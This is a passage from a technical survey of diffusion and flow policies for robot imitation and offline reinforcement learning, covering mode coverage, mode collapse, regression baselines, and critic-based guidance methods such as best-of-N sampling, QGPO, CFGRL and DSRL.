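Vu and colleagues trained policies in simulation on a task with a two-dimensional state, trying values of L from 2 to 512 and averaging over 50 runs. With 256 trajectories per update, the extra cost relative to a reference controller was 71 at L = 2, lowest at L = 48 and 129 at L = 512. The best L rose from 32 with 64 trajectories to 48 with 256 and 64 with 2,048. This doubling is close to the 2.4-fold increase the theory predicts, given how coarsely L was sampled. The network also grew wider as L increased, and part of the increase in cost at high L came from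 unstable training, which the theory leaves out.

They advise choosing L according to the amount of data, then picking a network that stays within that limit. The constants in the formula are unknown, so it gives only how L should grow with the data, and a designer still has to try several values. The growth is slow, and with a ten-dimensional state, ten times the data justifies raising L by about a third.

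### Actions left in the gap

With a deterministic sampler, denoising is a single function from starting noise to action. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, study how this function's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the action can change as the noise changes, limits the modes a policy can cover. A continuous function cannot jump from one mode to another, so some starting noises must lead to actions in between. These actions are off-support, meaning unlike any in the training data for that state.

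Consider two equally likely modes with an empty gap of 1.6 between them, and a function with a slope of at most 16. Two starting noises that lead to different modes must be at least 1.6/16 = 0.1 apart. The noises that lead into the gap therefore fill a strip at least 0.1 wide. With equal modes the strip lies around zero, where the bell curve has a height of about 0.4, so it contains at least about

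0.4 × 1.6/16 = 4%

of the samples. Adding action dimensions does not help. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a general inequality that gives the same 4% in any number of dimensions. The formula in Datres and colleagues gives 2% for this case, because it counts only half of the strip.

At a slope of 160 the minimum falls to 0.4%. Removing the gap samples altogether is impractical. Exactly copying two bell curves with standard deviation 0.05 and centres 1.6 apart, like two opposite clusters in the bandit, would need a slope of about 10⁵⁴, according to Salmona and colleagues' formula.

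Diffusion policies have an advantage because the required slope applies to the whole denoising procedure, and the slopes of successive steps can multiply. Ten steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.32 stretch them by 16 in total, while two steps would need a factor of 4 each. This may be why Wang and colleagues saw stray actions with only 2 steps. Salmona and colleagues trained three types of generative model on two bell curves, and the diffusion model left fewer samples between the modes than a single-pass generator, even though its network had a much smaller slope. On image data, the diffusion model separated the two modes but got their proportions wrong. A policy with this error could fail to preserve an 80/20 split between two grips even if it left no actions in the gap.

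The stretching happens mostly near the end of denoising. *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that, under its smoothness conditions, the upper bound on a flow's slope grows like 1/(1 − t) as t approaches 1, the clean action. The slope grows faster when the actions are two exact points. For the actions +1 and −1, the slope of the exact velocity at the midpoint is −1 at the start, 2 at t = 0.5 and 95 at t = 0.8. Datres and colleagues warn that training methods that keep a network smooth for stability can therefore merge modes or fill the gaps between them.

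They tested the trade-off with flow policies on four simulated navigation tasks, in which the policy receives one image and generates a path of 60 points. The table gives slopes as multiples of the distance between modes. The needed slope is the one their formula requires for every mode to receive at least 1% of the samples and the gaps at most 1%.

| Task | Modes | Slope needed | Slope measured | Success rate |
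|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 4.0 | 17.7 | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 20 | 2.6 | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 20 | 1.7 | 41% |

On the two tasks with 16 modes, the policies covered nearly all the modes but still failed more than half the time. When Datres and colleagues interpolated between modes, 46% of the paths were invalid on Radial and 55% on Corridor. The tasks differ in more than slope, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of slope, but the failures occur where the formula predicts. A policy that outputs a single average path failed every time on all four tasks.

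## Does multimodality explain the performance gains?

Researchers designed the bandit and navigation tasks above to have several modes, and a policy that averages the modes fails on them. Ordinary robot demonstrations may be different. When Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy in 2023, they and others attributed much of its advantage over regression (behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss) to multimodality, according to Pan and colleagues. The argument was that people do the same task in different ways, so regression averages their actions while a diffusion policy keeps them distinct.

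Experiments since late 2025 indicate that multimodality explains little of diffusion policies' advantage on standard imitation benchmarks. Trained diffusion policies also often keep only one mode, even when the data contain two.

### Regression with the same network

Pan and colleagues suspected that network differences had confounded earlier comparisons, because the diffusion policies had powerful modern networks and the regression policies usually did not. In December 2025 they compared both kinds of policy using identical networks. They took a flow policy's network, fixed its noisy-action and time inputs at zero, and trained it to output the recorded action chunk directly. They did this with three architectures and with the pretrained robot model π0, on 28 benchmarks whose inputs included exact states, camera images, point clouds and language commands.

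The flow policies beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, all of which require precision. One is Tool-Hang, in which a robot inserts a hook into a stand and hangs a tool on it. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, the usual example of a task with two routes. Pan and colleagues reported each method's results with its own best architecture, so the comparison shows regression at its best.

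They then looked for modes in the trained flow policies. They chose states where more than one course of action should work, such as the T-shaped block lying symmetrically between two routes, and sampled many actions from different starting noise. In each state, the actions formed a single cluster. On Push-T, every sampled trajectory went to the same side.

A second check was to average 64 sampled actions and execute the mean. If the samples fell into separate modes, the mean would lie between them and success would drop sharply. It fell by two to four points:

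| Action executed | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, starting noise set to zero | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| One sample, random starting noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean of 64 samples | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Finally, Pan and colleagues removed the variety in actions by recording new demonstrations with a trained flow policy that always started from zero noise, so each state had only one action. Flow still beat regression, 0.72 to 0.64, but the gap was 8 points, compared with 20 on the original human data (0.78 to 0.58). The researchers acknowledge that the human data may contain hidden multimodality, and the smaller gap is consistent with that. But machine demonstrations also differ from human ones in other ways, such as having less random error, and this test cannot separate the effects.

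### How many modes the demonstrations have

Pan and colleagues think the modes are missing because the data are sparse. States have many dimensions and datasets have few demonstrations, so two conflicting actions rarely occur at nearly the same state. When one operator goes left and another goes right, their states usually differ a little, so a network can fit both by switching sharply between the two actions as the state changes.

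Regression can also learn such switches. In Kitchen, where a simulated arm does several chores in any order, regression and flow policies produced a similar variety of orders over 1,000 attempts. Pan and colleagues also measured how strongly the action responds to small changes in the state, to test whether repeated passes let a flow policy switch more sharply. The regression policies' actions responded more strongly on every task they measured, for example 1.71 against 1.41 on state-based Tool-Hang.

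In May 2026, Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes from the datasets themselves. Their diagnostic gathers the action chunks recorded at nearby states, groups them with a mixture of bell curves, and counts the groups that hold at least 2.5% of the actions. On their navigation tasks, where the answer is known, it found 2.0, 4.0 and about 16 modes. On robot datasets it gave these averages:

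| Dataset | Chunks of 10 actions | Chunks of 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

An average over all states can hide the few that have two modes. A dataset would average 1.07 modes if 7% of its states had two and the rest had one, and one mistake in such a state can ruin an attempt. But the success rates, like the averages, suggest that multimodality matters little, because regression stayed competitive on the five simulated datasets.

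Datres and colleagues designed a physical tissue-grasping task for a surgical robot, with two valid ways to grasp. Regression averaged the two and failed every time. A latent-variable policy, from the same family as the CVAE in the bandit experiment, collapsed to one of the two grasps during training and still succeeded in 85% of attempts. A policy can therefore succeed on this task without keeping both grasps, as long as it doesn't average them.

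### Two passes and a little noise

If flow policies rarely use their ability to represent several modes, something else must explain their lead on precise tasks. A flow policy learns a distribution, receives random noise as input during training, and computes each action in several passes, each with its own training target. Pan and colleagues built policies with only some of these properties to find out which ones matter.

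Their minimal iterative policy (MIP) makes two passes through one network π, which takes the state, an action and a time:

first pass: â₁ = π(s, 0, 0)

second pass: â₂ = π(s, 0.9·â₁, 0.9)

In training, both passes learn to output the recorded action a. The second pass takes 0.9·a + 0.1·z as input, where z is random noise, instead of the first pass's guess. It therefore learns to correct an action that is slightly off. At decision time the policy adds no noise, so it produces exactly one action for each state and cannot represent two modes.

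MIP matched the flow policies with two passes instead of nine. On LIBERO-10, a set of manipulation tasks with language instructions, it succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Both the noise and the second pass were necessary. With noise but only one pass, the policy did no better than regression, and with two passes but no noise, it did worse. A likely reason is that, without noise, the second pass receives exactly 0.9·a in training, so it can reach zero error by dividing its input by 0.9 and doesn't learn to correct a bad first guess.

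The policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, so prediction error does not explain their different success rates. Pan and colleagues pushed the robot slightly off the demonstrated paths and recorded the action each policy produced there. They then measured the part of that action lying outside the space spanned by the expert's actions at neighbouring states. This part was smaller for the flow policy and for MIP. They call this property manifold adherence: even in an unfamiliar state, the action looks like something an expert would do nearby. It may matter most for precise work such as inserting a peg, which still goes in if it moves a little too slowly along the right line but jams if it moves sideways. Pan and colleagues offer this link as a conjecture, and they know of no mechanism by which repeated passes would produce the effect.

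### Heavy-tailed errors

Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, object that the test on unfamiliar states cannot distinguish manifold adherence from ordinary generalisation, and look for the cause in the training loss instead. Squared error is the right loss if prediction errors follow a bell curve of the same width in every state. In the robot data they examined, the typical error varied from state to state, and very large errors were more common than under a bell curve. With this loss, each example influences the network in proportion to its error, so a minority of badly predicted examples dominated training.

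A flow policy avoids much of this because its network receives a noisy version of the target action, x_t = t·a + (1 − t)·z. Even a rule that ignores the state and outputs x_t/t as the velocity has an error of exactly z/t. That error depends only on the added noise, however unusual the demonstration was, and it is small near the end of denoising, where t is close to 1.

Zhou and colleagues put the same protection into a regression policy that needs a single pass. The network outputs an action and an expected error size σ(s), and it learns by the loss

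ℓ = (d/2) log σ² + ((ν + d)/2) log(1 + ‖r‖²/(νσ²))

Here r is the error, d is the number of values in the action chunk, and ν controls how much outliers affect the loss. This is the likelihood of a Student-t distribution, which has one peak like a bell curve but heavier tails. With the recommended ν = 4d, an error four times the expected size pulls on the predicted action only as hard as an error of the expected size. Under squared error, it would pull four times as hard.

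On nine Robomimic tasks with the same U-Net architecture, average success over the last ten saved policies was 72% for policies trained with squared error, 85% for Chi et al.'s Diffusion Policy and 86% for policies trained with the Student-t loss. With a transformer, the figures were 75%, 84% and 83%. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained robot models in five settings. The Student-t loss beat squared error in all five and beat flow matching in three.

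The 12-point gap between squared error and diffusion is larger than the results of Pan and colleagues suggest. Part of this discrepancy may be due to architecture, which Zhou and colleagues held fixed. The two groups agree that a policy with a single output per state can match a generative one on these tasks, but they disagree about why. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of prediction errors does not explain how small errors in a few states can make a whole attempt fail.

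### Policies that collapse to one mode

Before diffusion policies became common, researchers were already counting which demonstrated choices a cloned policy keeps. In *Behavior Transformers* (2022), a nearest-neighbour policy at a junction in a driving simulator turned right 99% of the time and never turned left. Diffusion policies were supposed to prevent this loss of demonstrated choices.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested diffusion policies on Push-T with the block turned 180° from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise works equally well. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. Even so, the ten policies pushed in their preferred direction in an average of 97.6% of attempts, and eight used only one direction in all 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied between training runs.

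The sampling procedure was not the cause. Zhang and colleagues computed an exact denoiser from the recorded actions, as in the two-action example above, and ran it with the same sampler. It produced both directions about equally often. From 256 starting noises, its samples matched 174 different recorded chunks, while samples from the trained networks matched 2.6 on average. Zhang and colleagues also moved the noisy action along the line from one mode to the other, at the noise level where the modes begin to separate. The predicted clean action moved over a range of 4.29 with the exact denoiser but only 0.24 with the trained one, which is too little to send different noise to different modes.

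One cause of collapse is the way researchers record demonstrations. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that each recorded observation normally comes with just one action, and that a large enough network memorises the pair. They trained policies on 1,000 examples of a task with four valid modes. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the policy reproduced a single mode per observation. With 100 actions for each of 10 observations, it covered all four modes evenly. Given 100,000 examples, the one-action policy also recovered the modes by generalising across observations. This fits the earlier bandit result, where Wang and colleagues had 10,000 actions for a single state. But sparse data cannot fully explain the Push-T collapse, because those demonstrations contained both directions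 for the same starting position.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the policy's preference for one mode to the random pairing of actions with noise during training, which gives the network no consistent signal about which noise belongs to which mode. They instead pair the noise samples and action chunks in each batch to minimize the total distance between partners. Clockwise chunks then tend to receive noise from one region and counterclockwise chunks from another. On Push-T, the share of the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35%, and the block covered 95% of its target with both pairing methods.

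Recovering modes did not noticeably raise success on any of the seven tasks tested, and it lowered success on several. In a four-mode task of rotating an object marked with a QR code, success fell from 87% to 73%, partly because the recovered fourth mode worked in only 40% of attempts. On two tasks with a physical humanoid robot, the policy went from always using one arm to using each arm half the time, while success fell from 75% to 60% and from 100% to 90%. Each of these two results comes from a single training run. In all these tests, every mode works equally well, which is when a second mode is least useful.

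Other methods control modes through the starting noise of a flow policy. According to *MOSS* (2026), flow policies tend to copy the proportions in the data, so a rarely demonstrated mode stays rare. Its method gradually separates the starting noise of different modes as the robot approaches a fork. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, add noise only where the demonstrations diverge. Their flow starts from

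(1 − w) · (recent actions) + w · z

and a small network sets w between 0 and 1 for each action dimension. Training raises w where similar recent movements led to different next actions. Elsewhere the policy starts mostly from what the robot has just done, which makes the action easier to learn. On four physical tasks, Jia and colleagues report a 16.67% improvement in average success over ordinary flow matching, with much less delay. Many robot tasks have only a few forks, and this result suggests that a policy pays for randomness it does not use in between.

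### When a second option is useful

A second mode is useful when the first one fails, or when another procedure chooses among the policy's samples. Chew Chia and colleagues studied the second case with a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck. In the state they illustrate, all ten samples from their standard diffusion policy were the same grasp, so a search procedure had nothing to choose between. They then trained a policy on data in which a planning program, acting as the demonstrator, supplied ten actions for each recorded state. Its ten samples included three of the four possible grasps.

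This second policy did much better when a simulator tried out ten candidates and picked the best one. The standard policy improved when given 100 candidates, but still did much worse than the second policy. Repeated rounds of search and retraining also made the second policy faster but barely changed the standard policy's speed. The extra queries to the planner took about 30 times as much computation as ordinary data collection, and a human operator could not easily repeat a choice ten times from the same physical state.

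Blocked routes are the clearest case of multimodality helping in online reinforcement learning. In *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient*, Li, Krohn and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion policies on mazes and robot arm tasks with several solutions. They found that other diffusion methods quickly collapsed to one solution, usually the first they discovered. The critic causes this collapse because the reward for reaching the goal raises the values along the first successful route, which draws the policy back to it.

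To counter the collapse, the DDiffPG algorithm rewards the agent for visiting new states, groups successful trajectories by similarity, and trains a separate critic for each group. It shifts each stored action in the direction that its group's critic rates higher, then trains the policy on a mixture of these actions with the usual denoising loss. The policy also takes a group label as input, so a user can request a particular route.

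Li and colleagues put new obstacles in the mazes and used a simple planner that switched to another route whenever the agent had stood still for ten steps. It succeeded far more often than the other methods, which got stuck at the obstacle. In a maze with two goals, DDiffPG also found the more distant goal, which had the higher reward, while the other methods tended to settle on the nearer one.

On the unchanged tasks, DDiffPG performed about as well as its competitors and did not learn faster overall. TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action, was among the fastest learners in several mazes and led on two of the four arm tasks. DDiffPG took about five times as long to train as TD3. DDiffPG's advantage appeared mainly when the environment changed or when the first solution found was a poor one.

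### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Apart from the DDiffPG experiments, nearly all this evidence comes from policies that clone demonstrations without a reward. Pan and colleagues leave open whether noise and repeated passes help as much when a policy learns from rewards. Still, their results imply that a diffusion policy's win over a Gaussian one on a reward benchmark doesn't show that it used several modes. A fair test needs to give both policies the same network and chunk length.

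Some improvements also do not depend on the type of policy. Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, add a loss term that trains the policy to match how the action changes from one step to the next, as well as the action itself. The term applies to deterministic, Gaussian and flow policies, and they report gains on D4RL and another benchmark from adding it to existing offline reinforcement learning methods.

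The finding that mode collapse does little harm is less likely to carry over to offline reinforcement learning. In the imitation experiments, competent demonstrators supplied every mode, so a policy could settle on any of them and still do well. Offline reinforcement learning often starts from mixed data whose modes differ in value, and a cloned policy may collapse to a worse one because cloning doesn't take value into account.

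Suppose the left grip on the can makes up 80% of the data and the right grip 20%, but the right grip is better. Best-of-N sampling draws N actions from the cloned policy and executes the one the critic rates highest. If the policy reproduces the data's proportions and N = 10, at least one sample is a right grip 89% of the time. If the policy has collapsed as far as the average Push-T policy and produces the right grip only 2.4% of the time, that chance falls to 22%. In the remaining cases, even a perfect critic cannot choose the right grip, because it is not among the samples.

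## Steering the denoising with a value function at decision time

A diffusion policy trained by behavior cloning reproduces both the good and the bad actions in its data. The least intrusive way to improve it is to leave the denoiser unchanged and use a critic when the policy acts. Best-of-N sampling uses the critic after denoising, value guidance uses it during denoising, and noise-space steering uses it before denoising starts. A related method gives the denoiser an extra input that marks good actions. None of these methods trains the denoiser with gradients from the critic.

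### Best-of-N sampling

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposed Selecting from Behavior Candidates (SfBC). For each state, SfBC draws a set of actions from the cloned policy, rates each with the critic, and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). With enough candidates, the chosen actions follow π* ∝ ν exp(Q/λ), the solution to the regularised objective. SfBC doesn't compute Z or the density of an action, so it suits diffusion policies, which have no simple density formula.

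Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) found in *IDQL* that executing the highest-rated candidate usually scores better than the random pick, because the random pick sometimes lands on a poor action. For the two grips on the can, rated 0.5 and 0.6, the random pick at λ = 0.1 chooses the better grip, on the right, about 40% of the time, compared with 89% for the best of ten candidates.

IDQL trains its critic without sampling from the policy at all. A second network, V(s), learns from recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

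|τ − 1(Q < V)| · (Q − V)²

At τ = 0.9, recorded actions rated above V count nine times as much as those rated below it, so V settles near the value of the better recorded actions. The training target for Q is then r + γV(s′), which uses no unrecorded actions. Keeping the critic separate from the policy also saves computation. Training took 60 minutes, compared with 240 for Diffusion-QL and 785 for SfBC.

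The benefit was largest on AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. IDQL averaged 79 there, while IQL, which trains its critic the same way but fits a Gaussian policy, averaged 63. On the walking and running tasks, IDQL averaged 82 and IQL averaged 77.

The number of candidates, N, controls how far the policy can move from the data. If a tenth of the policy's samples are good, 16 candidates include a good one 81% of the time, and 64 candidates almost always do. But a larger N also makes the policy more likely to execute an action that the critic overrates. Suppose 1% of the samples are stray actions that the critic wrongly rates above everything else. The policy then executes one of them 15% of the time with N = 16 and 47% with N = 64.

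Hansen-Estruch and colleagues saw this trade-off. A plain feed-forward denoiser produced many outliers even on simple two-dimensional data, and its D4RL scores fell as N grew, especially on AntMaze. A residual network with layer normalisation produced fewer outliers, and with it a larger N raised scores on the walking and running tasks and made little difference on AntMaze. A more accurate denoiser therefore allows a larger N, even with the same critic.

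Some methods that train the policy in other ways also apply best-of-N at the end, which makes them harder to compare. Diffusion-QL, for example, picks from 50 candidates. Its average score on the walking and running tasks fell from 86.3 to 75.6 when Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed that step in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

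Best-of-N also helps less as a policy improves. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain as the highest Q among the candidates minus their average Q. This difference shrinks during online training because the policy concentrates and the candidates become more alike. Drawing more candidates helps but takes more computation per decision. This is one reason to use the critic's gradient, which gives a direction of improvement even when all the samples are similar.

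### Why adding the gradient of Q is wrong

The formula for π* seems to give a simple recipe for value guidance. Take the logarithm of π* = ν exp(Q/λ)/Z and differentiate with respect to the action. Z does not depend on the action, so it drops out:

∇ log π*(a|s) = ∇ log ν(a|s) + ∇Q(s,a)/λ

The first term on the right is the score of the reference policy, which the cloned denoiser already supplies, so the sampler seems to need only to add ∇Q/λ at every denoising step. *Modular Diffusion Policy Training* (Chen and Fleming, 2025) describes a practical version that shifts the predicted noise by a multiple of ∇Q, evaluated at the noisy action.

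However, the equation holds only for clean actions. The critic has learned from clean actions too, so its gradient at a mostly random input may be meaningless. Even a perfect critic would not fix the recipe, because the sampler needs the score of the noisy version of π*. Write q(a^k|a^0) for the probability of reaching a^k by adding noise to a^0. Then

π*_k(a^k|s) = ∫ q(a^k|a^0) π*(a^0|s) da^0

∝ ∫ q(a^k|a^0) ν(a^0|s) exp(Q(s,a^0)/λ) da^0

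= ν_k(a^k|s) · E[ exp(Q(s,a^0)/λ) | a^k ]

The last line uses Bayes' rule. The expectation runs over all the clean actions that could have produced a^k, each weighted by its probability under the reference policy. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇ log π*_k(a^k|s) = ∇ log ν_k(a^k|s) + ∇ log E[ exp(Q(s,a^0)/λ) | a^k ]

The second term on the right is the exact guidance. At k = 0 the clean action is known, and the term reduces to ∇Q/λ. At every other step it depends on which clean actions could have produced the current noisy action.

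The example with two equally likely actions, +1 and −1, shows how much this matters. Let Q(a) = (1 + a)/2, so that +1 is worth 1 and −1 is worth 0, and let λ = 1. The correct policy puts 73% on +1. Write p for the probability that the clean action was +1, given the noisy action a. The exact guidance is the slope of log(p·e + 1 − p), and at a = 0 it works out to

0.462 · √ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)

The exact slope is 0.05 at ᾱ = 0.01, 0.26 at ᾱ = 0.2 and 2.1 at ᾱ = 0.8, while the plain gradient of Q is 0.5 at every noise level. Plain guidance is therefore about ten times too strong near the start of denoising, when the sample contains almost no information about the final action, and four times too weak near the end.

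These errors do not cancel. With an exact denoiser and many small deterministic steps, the plain gradient puts 88% of samples on +1 when the schedule starts from 0.6% signal, and 99% when it starts from 0.01%. With the second schedule, the sampler spends longer at noise levels where the push is too strong, so the choice of schedule changes how greedy the policy is, though it should not affect the policy.

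A common alternative evaluates the critic at the predicted clean action, â, and differentiates through the denoiser. This keeps the critic's input closer to the actions it was trained on and needs no extra network. Lu and colleagues show that it is still inexact, because it takes the value of an average action, whereas the correct term averages exp(Q/λ) over the possible actions. Training a network with squared error to predict Q from the noisy action is also inexact, because it averages Q before taking the exponential.

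In the two-action example, the error grows as the temperature falls:

| Guidance at ᾱ = 0.2 and a = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of Q at the noisy action | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Gradient of Q at the predicted clean action | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Exact guidance | 0.26 | 0.56 |

At a low temperature λ, the −1 is negligible next to exp(Q/λ), and the exact term becomes the slope of log p. Lowering λ further doesn't change the exact term, while the approximate terms keep growing as 1/λ. Lu and colleagues likewise found in two-dimensional tests that their method's advantage over the approximations was greatest at low temperatures, which users choose to get a strongly improved policy.

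Approximate guidance can still be useful if its errors are limited. Ding and colleagues evaluate Q at the predicted clean action, but apply guidance only in the last few denoising steps, when that prediction is more reliable. They also discard the critic's most optimistic estimates. They use the guided actions only as training targets, so the robot runs the policy without guidance.

### Learning the exact term

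The exact term contains an expectation inside a logarithm, which is hard to estimate from samples. Q-guided policy optimization (QGPO), by Lu and colleagues, trains a separate network f(s, a^k, k) to approximate it. Sampling uses only the gradient of f with respect to the noisy action a^k, so f can be off by a constant that doesn't depend on the action, as long as the differences between its values for different noisy actions are right.

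Training f requires several actions for the same state, but a dataset of continuous states usually has just one. QGPO generates the rest with the cloned diffusion policy, and training then goes as follows:

1. Draw M clean actions for a state and compute Q for each.
2. Turn the values into target weights, w_i = exp(Q_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(Q_j/λ).
3. Add noise to all M actions at the same level k, with separate noise for each.
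4. Compute f for each noisy action and adjust f to reduce the cross-entropy

−Σ_i w_i log( exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j) )

This is a classification loss in which the "correct class" is spread over the actions according to their value. Lu and colleagues call the method contrastive energy prediction. The loss compares noisy actions, but its targets come from clean ones. Several clean actions with different weights could have produced the same noisy action, so the best prediction is their average weight, proportional to E[exp(Q/λ) | a^k]. The network f is the logarithm of that average, up to a constant.

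With unlimited data and network capacity, minimising an unnormalised form of this loss yields the exact gradient. The version above divides the weights by their sum, which introduces a bias that shrinks as M grows. Lu and colleagues accept this bias because training with the unnormalised exponential weights was unstable.

At decision time, the sampler replaces the predicted noise ε_θ with ε_θ − √(1 − ᾱ_k)·∇f. QGPO takes 15 denoising steps and draws a single action. It reuses the generated actions to train its critic, so it need not run the guided sampler during training. The table compares average D4RL scores, with the IDQL row from Hansen-Estruch and colleagues and the others from Lu and colleagues.

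| Method | Use of the critic | Walking and running | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Trains a Gaussian policy | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| SfBC | Picks among 32 samples | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| IDQL | Picks the best of N samples | 82.1 | 79.1 |
| QGPO | Guides one sample | 86.6 | 78.3 |

QGPO scores highest on the walking and running tasks, but IDQL matches it on AntMaze without any guidance. The methods train their critics differently, so the table does not isolate the benefit of exact guidance. Scores from different papers are also only roughly comparable. Diffusion-QL averages 70 on AntMaze in its original results but 26 in Lu and colleagues' rerun, which scored each policy at the end of training.

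Chen and Fleming give some evidence that the critic and the policy need not be trained together. They used a critic trained for IDQL to guide a separately trained Diffusion-QL policy. The combination eventually matched Diffusion-QL, the better of the two original methods. They tested it on a few simulated walking and running tasks, with three training runs each.

### Conditioning on optimality

Gradient guidance depends on the critic's slope, which can be wrong even where the critic's values are roughly right. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids the slope by turning the critic's output into a label. Its method, CFGRL, adapts classifier-free guidance, which image generators use to follow a text prompt more closely.

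CFGRL first computes the advantage of each recorded action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. The label o is 1 if the advantage is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A flow policy then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions with o as an extra input. In 10% of training examples the code hides the label, so the same network also learns the ordinary cloned policy. At decision time, the sampler combines the two predicted velocities:

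v = (1 − w) · v(no label) + w · v(o = 1)

With w = 0 this is plain cloning, and with w = 1 it imitates only the actions labelled good. With w above 1, it exaggerates the difference between those two policies. By Bayes' rule, the score of the labelled policy minus the score of the unlabelled one equals ∇ log p(o = 1 | a^k, s), the direction that makes a good label more likely. The network learns this direction from actions at every noise level, so there is no need to differentiate a critic.

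With CFGRL, the user can set w after training, so one training run is enough to try several values. In other methods, training fixes the strength of the penalty for leaving the data, and finding a good value can take many runs.

The theoretical support for w > 1 is weak. Frans and colleagues show that a weight of w corresponds to multiplying the reference policy by f(A)^w, where f is an increasing function of the advantage. But their f is always 0 or 1, so w > 1 should give the same policy as w = 1. They found that larger values often help anyway. An and Zhou (2026) point out in *DPDP* that adding noise to a product of distributions does not generally give the product of the noisy distributions. This applies here too, so for any w other than 0 or 1, combining the two predictions at a noisy step is inexact, as is adding the plain gradient.

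The yes-or-no label also leaves out the size of the advantage. In the can example, the average value is 0.52, so the right grip's advantage is 0.08 and the left grip's is −0.02. CFGRL with w = 1 would always use the right grip, whether the gap in value was 0.1 or 0.001. If a small critic error reversed the order, the policy would always use the left grip instead.

Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with four other ways to get a policy from the same IQL critic. CFGRL had or tied for the highest average on 13 of 17 tasks, including all eight from Robomimic. On the Can task with demonstrations of mixed quality, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a diffusion policy trained on advantage-weighted examples. Results varied widely between training runs on the other nine tasks, which came from OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks for offline learning. CFGRL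 can also condition on a goal instead of using a critic. On a cube task with camera input, setting w to 3 raised success from 13% to 37%.

In *π*0.6*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied the idea to a large vision-language-action model, using a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The robot attempts a task, people label whether it succeeded, and an operator may take over to correct a mistake. A value network learns from how past attempts ended to predict how many steps remain until success. This is less efficient than Bellman updates, but the network's errors do not feed into its later training targets. The model then receives, as part of its input, a binary indicator based on each action's advantage.

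RECAP trains on every recording, including failures, and can repeat the whole cycle. One model learns to generate actions both with and without the indicator (*ExToken*, 2026). Amin and colleagues chose conditioning because flow policies have no convenient action probability for policy-gradient methods, and because weighting examples by advantage effectively discards much of the data.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These results come from the whole procedure, including new practice and human corrections, so they do not measure the effect of conditioning alone.

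### Choosing the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the action is a fixed function of the state and the starting noise z, written a = g(s, z). Choosing z therefore determines the action in a given state, without any change to the denoiser.

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called DSRL, which treats the frozen diffusion policy as part of the environment. A small second policy takes the state as input and outputs the initial noise z, the diffusion policy turns z into an action, and the robot executes it. The small policy can be an ordinary Gaussian, so standard algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic can train it. Training requires only running the denoiser forwards, so it would work even with a model whose weights are private.

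Recorded datasets contain actions but not the noise that might have produced them, so it is hard to learn about z from them directly. DSRL's main variant therefore trains two critics. The first estimates Q(s,a) in the usual way, and the second estimates the value of a noise vector. To train the second, DSRL draws random z, computes the action g(s, z), and copies the first critic's value for that action. Because many noise vectors lead to nearly the same action, the second critic can learn about all of them from one attempt. On Robomimic's Square task, the simpler variant without this copying step needed about twice as much experience.

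In simulation, DSRL reached near-optimal performance with at least five to ten times less experience than other methods for improving diffusion policies. On physical robots, a policy cloned from ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes with DSRL. RLPD, a standard algorithm that learns from the same demonstrations and practice, never succeeded. Steering the pretrained robot model π0 raised its success at turning on a toaster from 5 to 18 out of 20 attempts. π0 generates 1,600 numbers at a time, and a reinforcement learning algorithm would struggle to explore such a large space without the pretrained model to turn noise into sensible movements.

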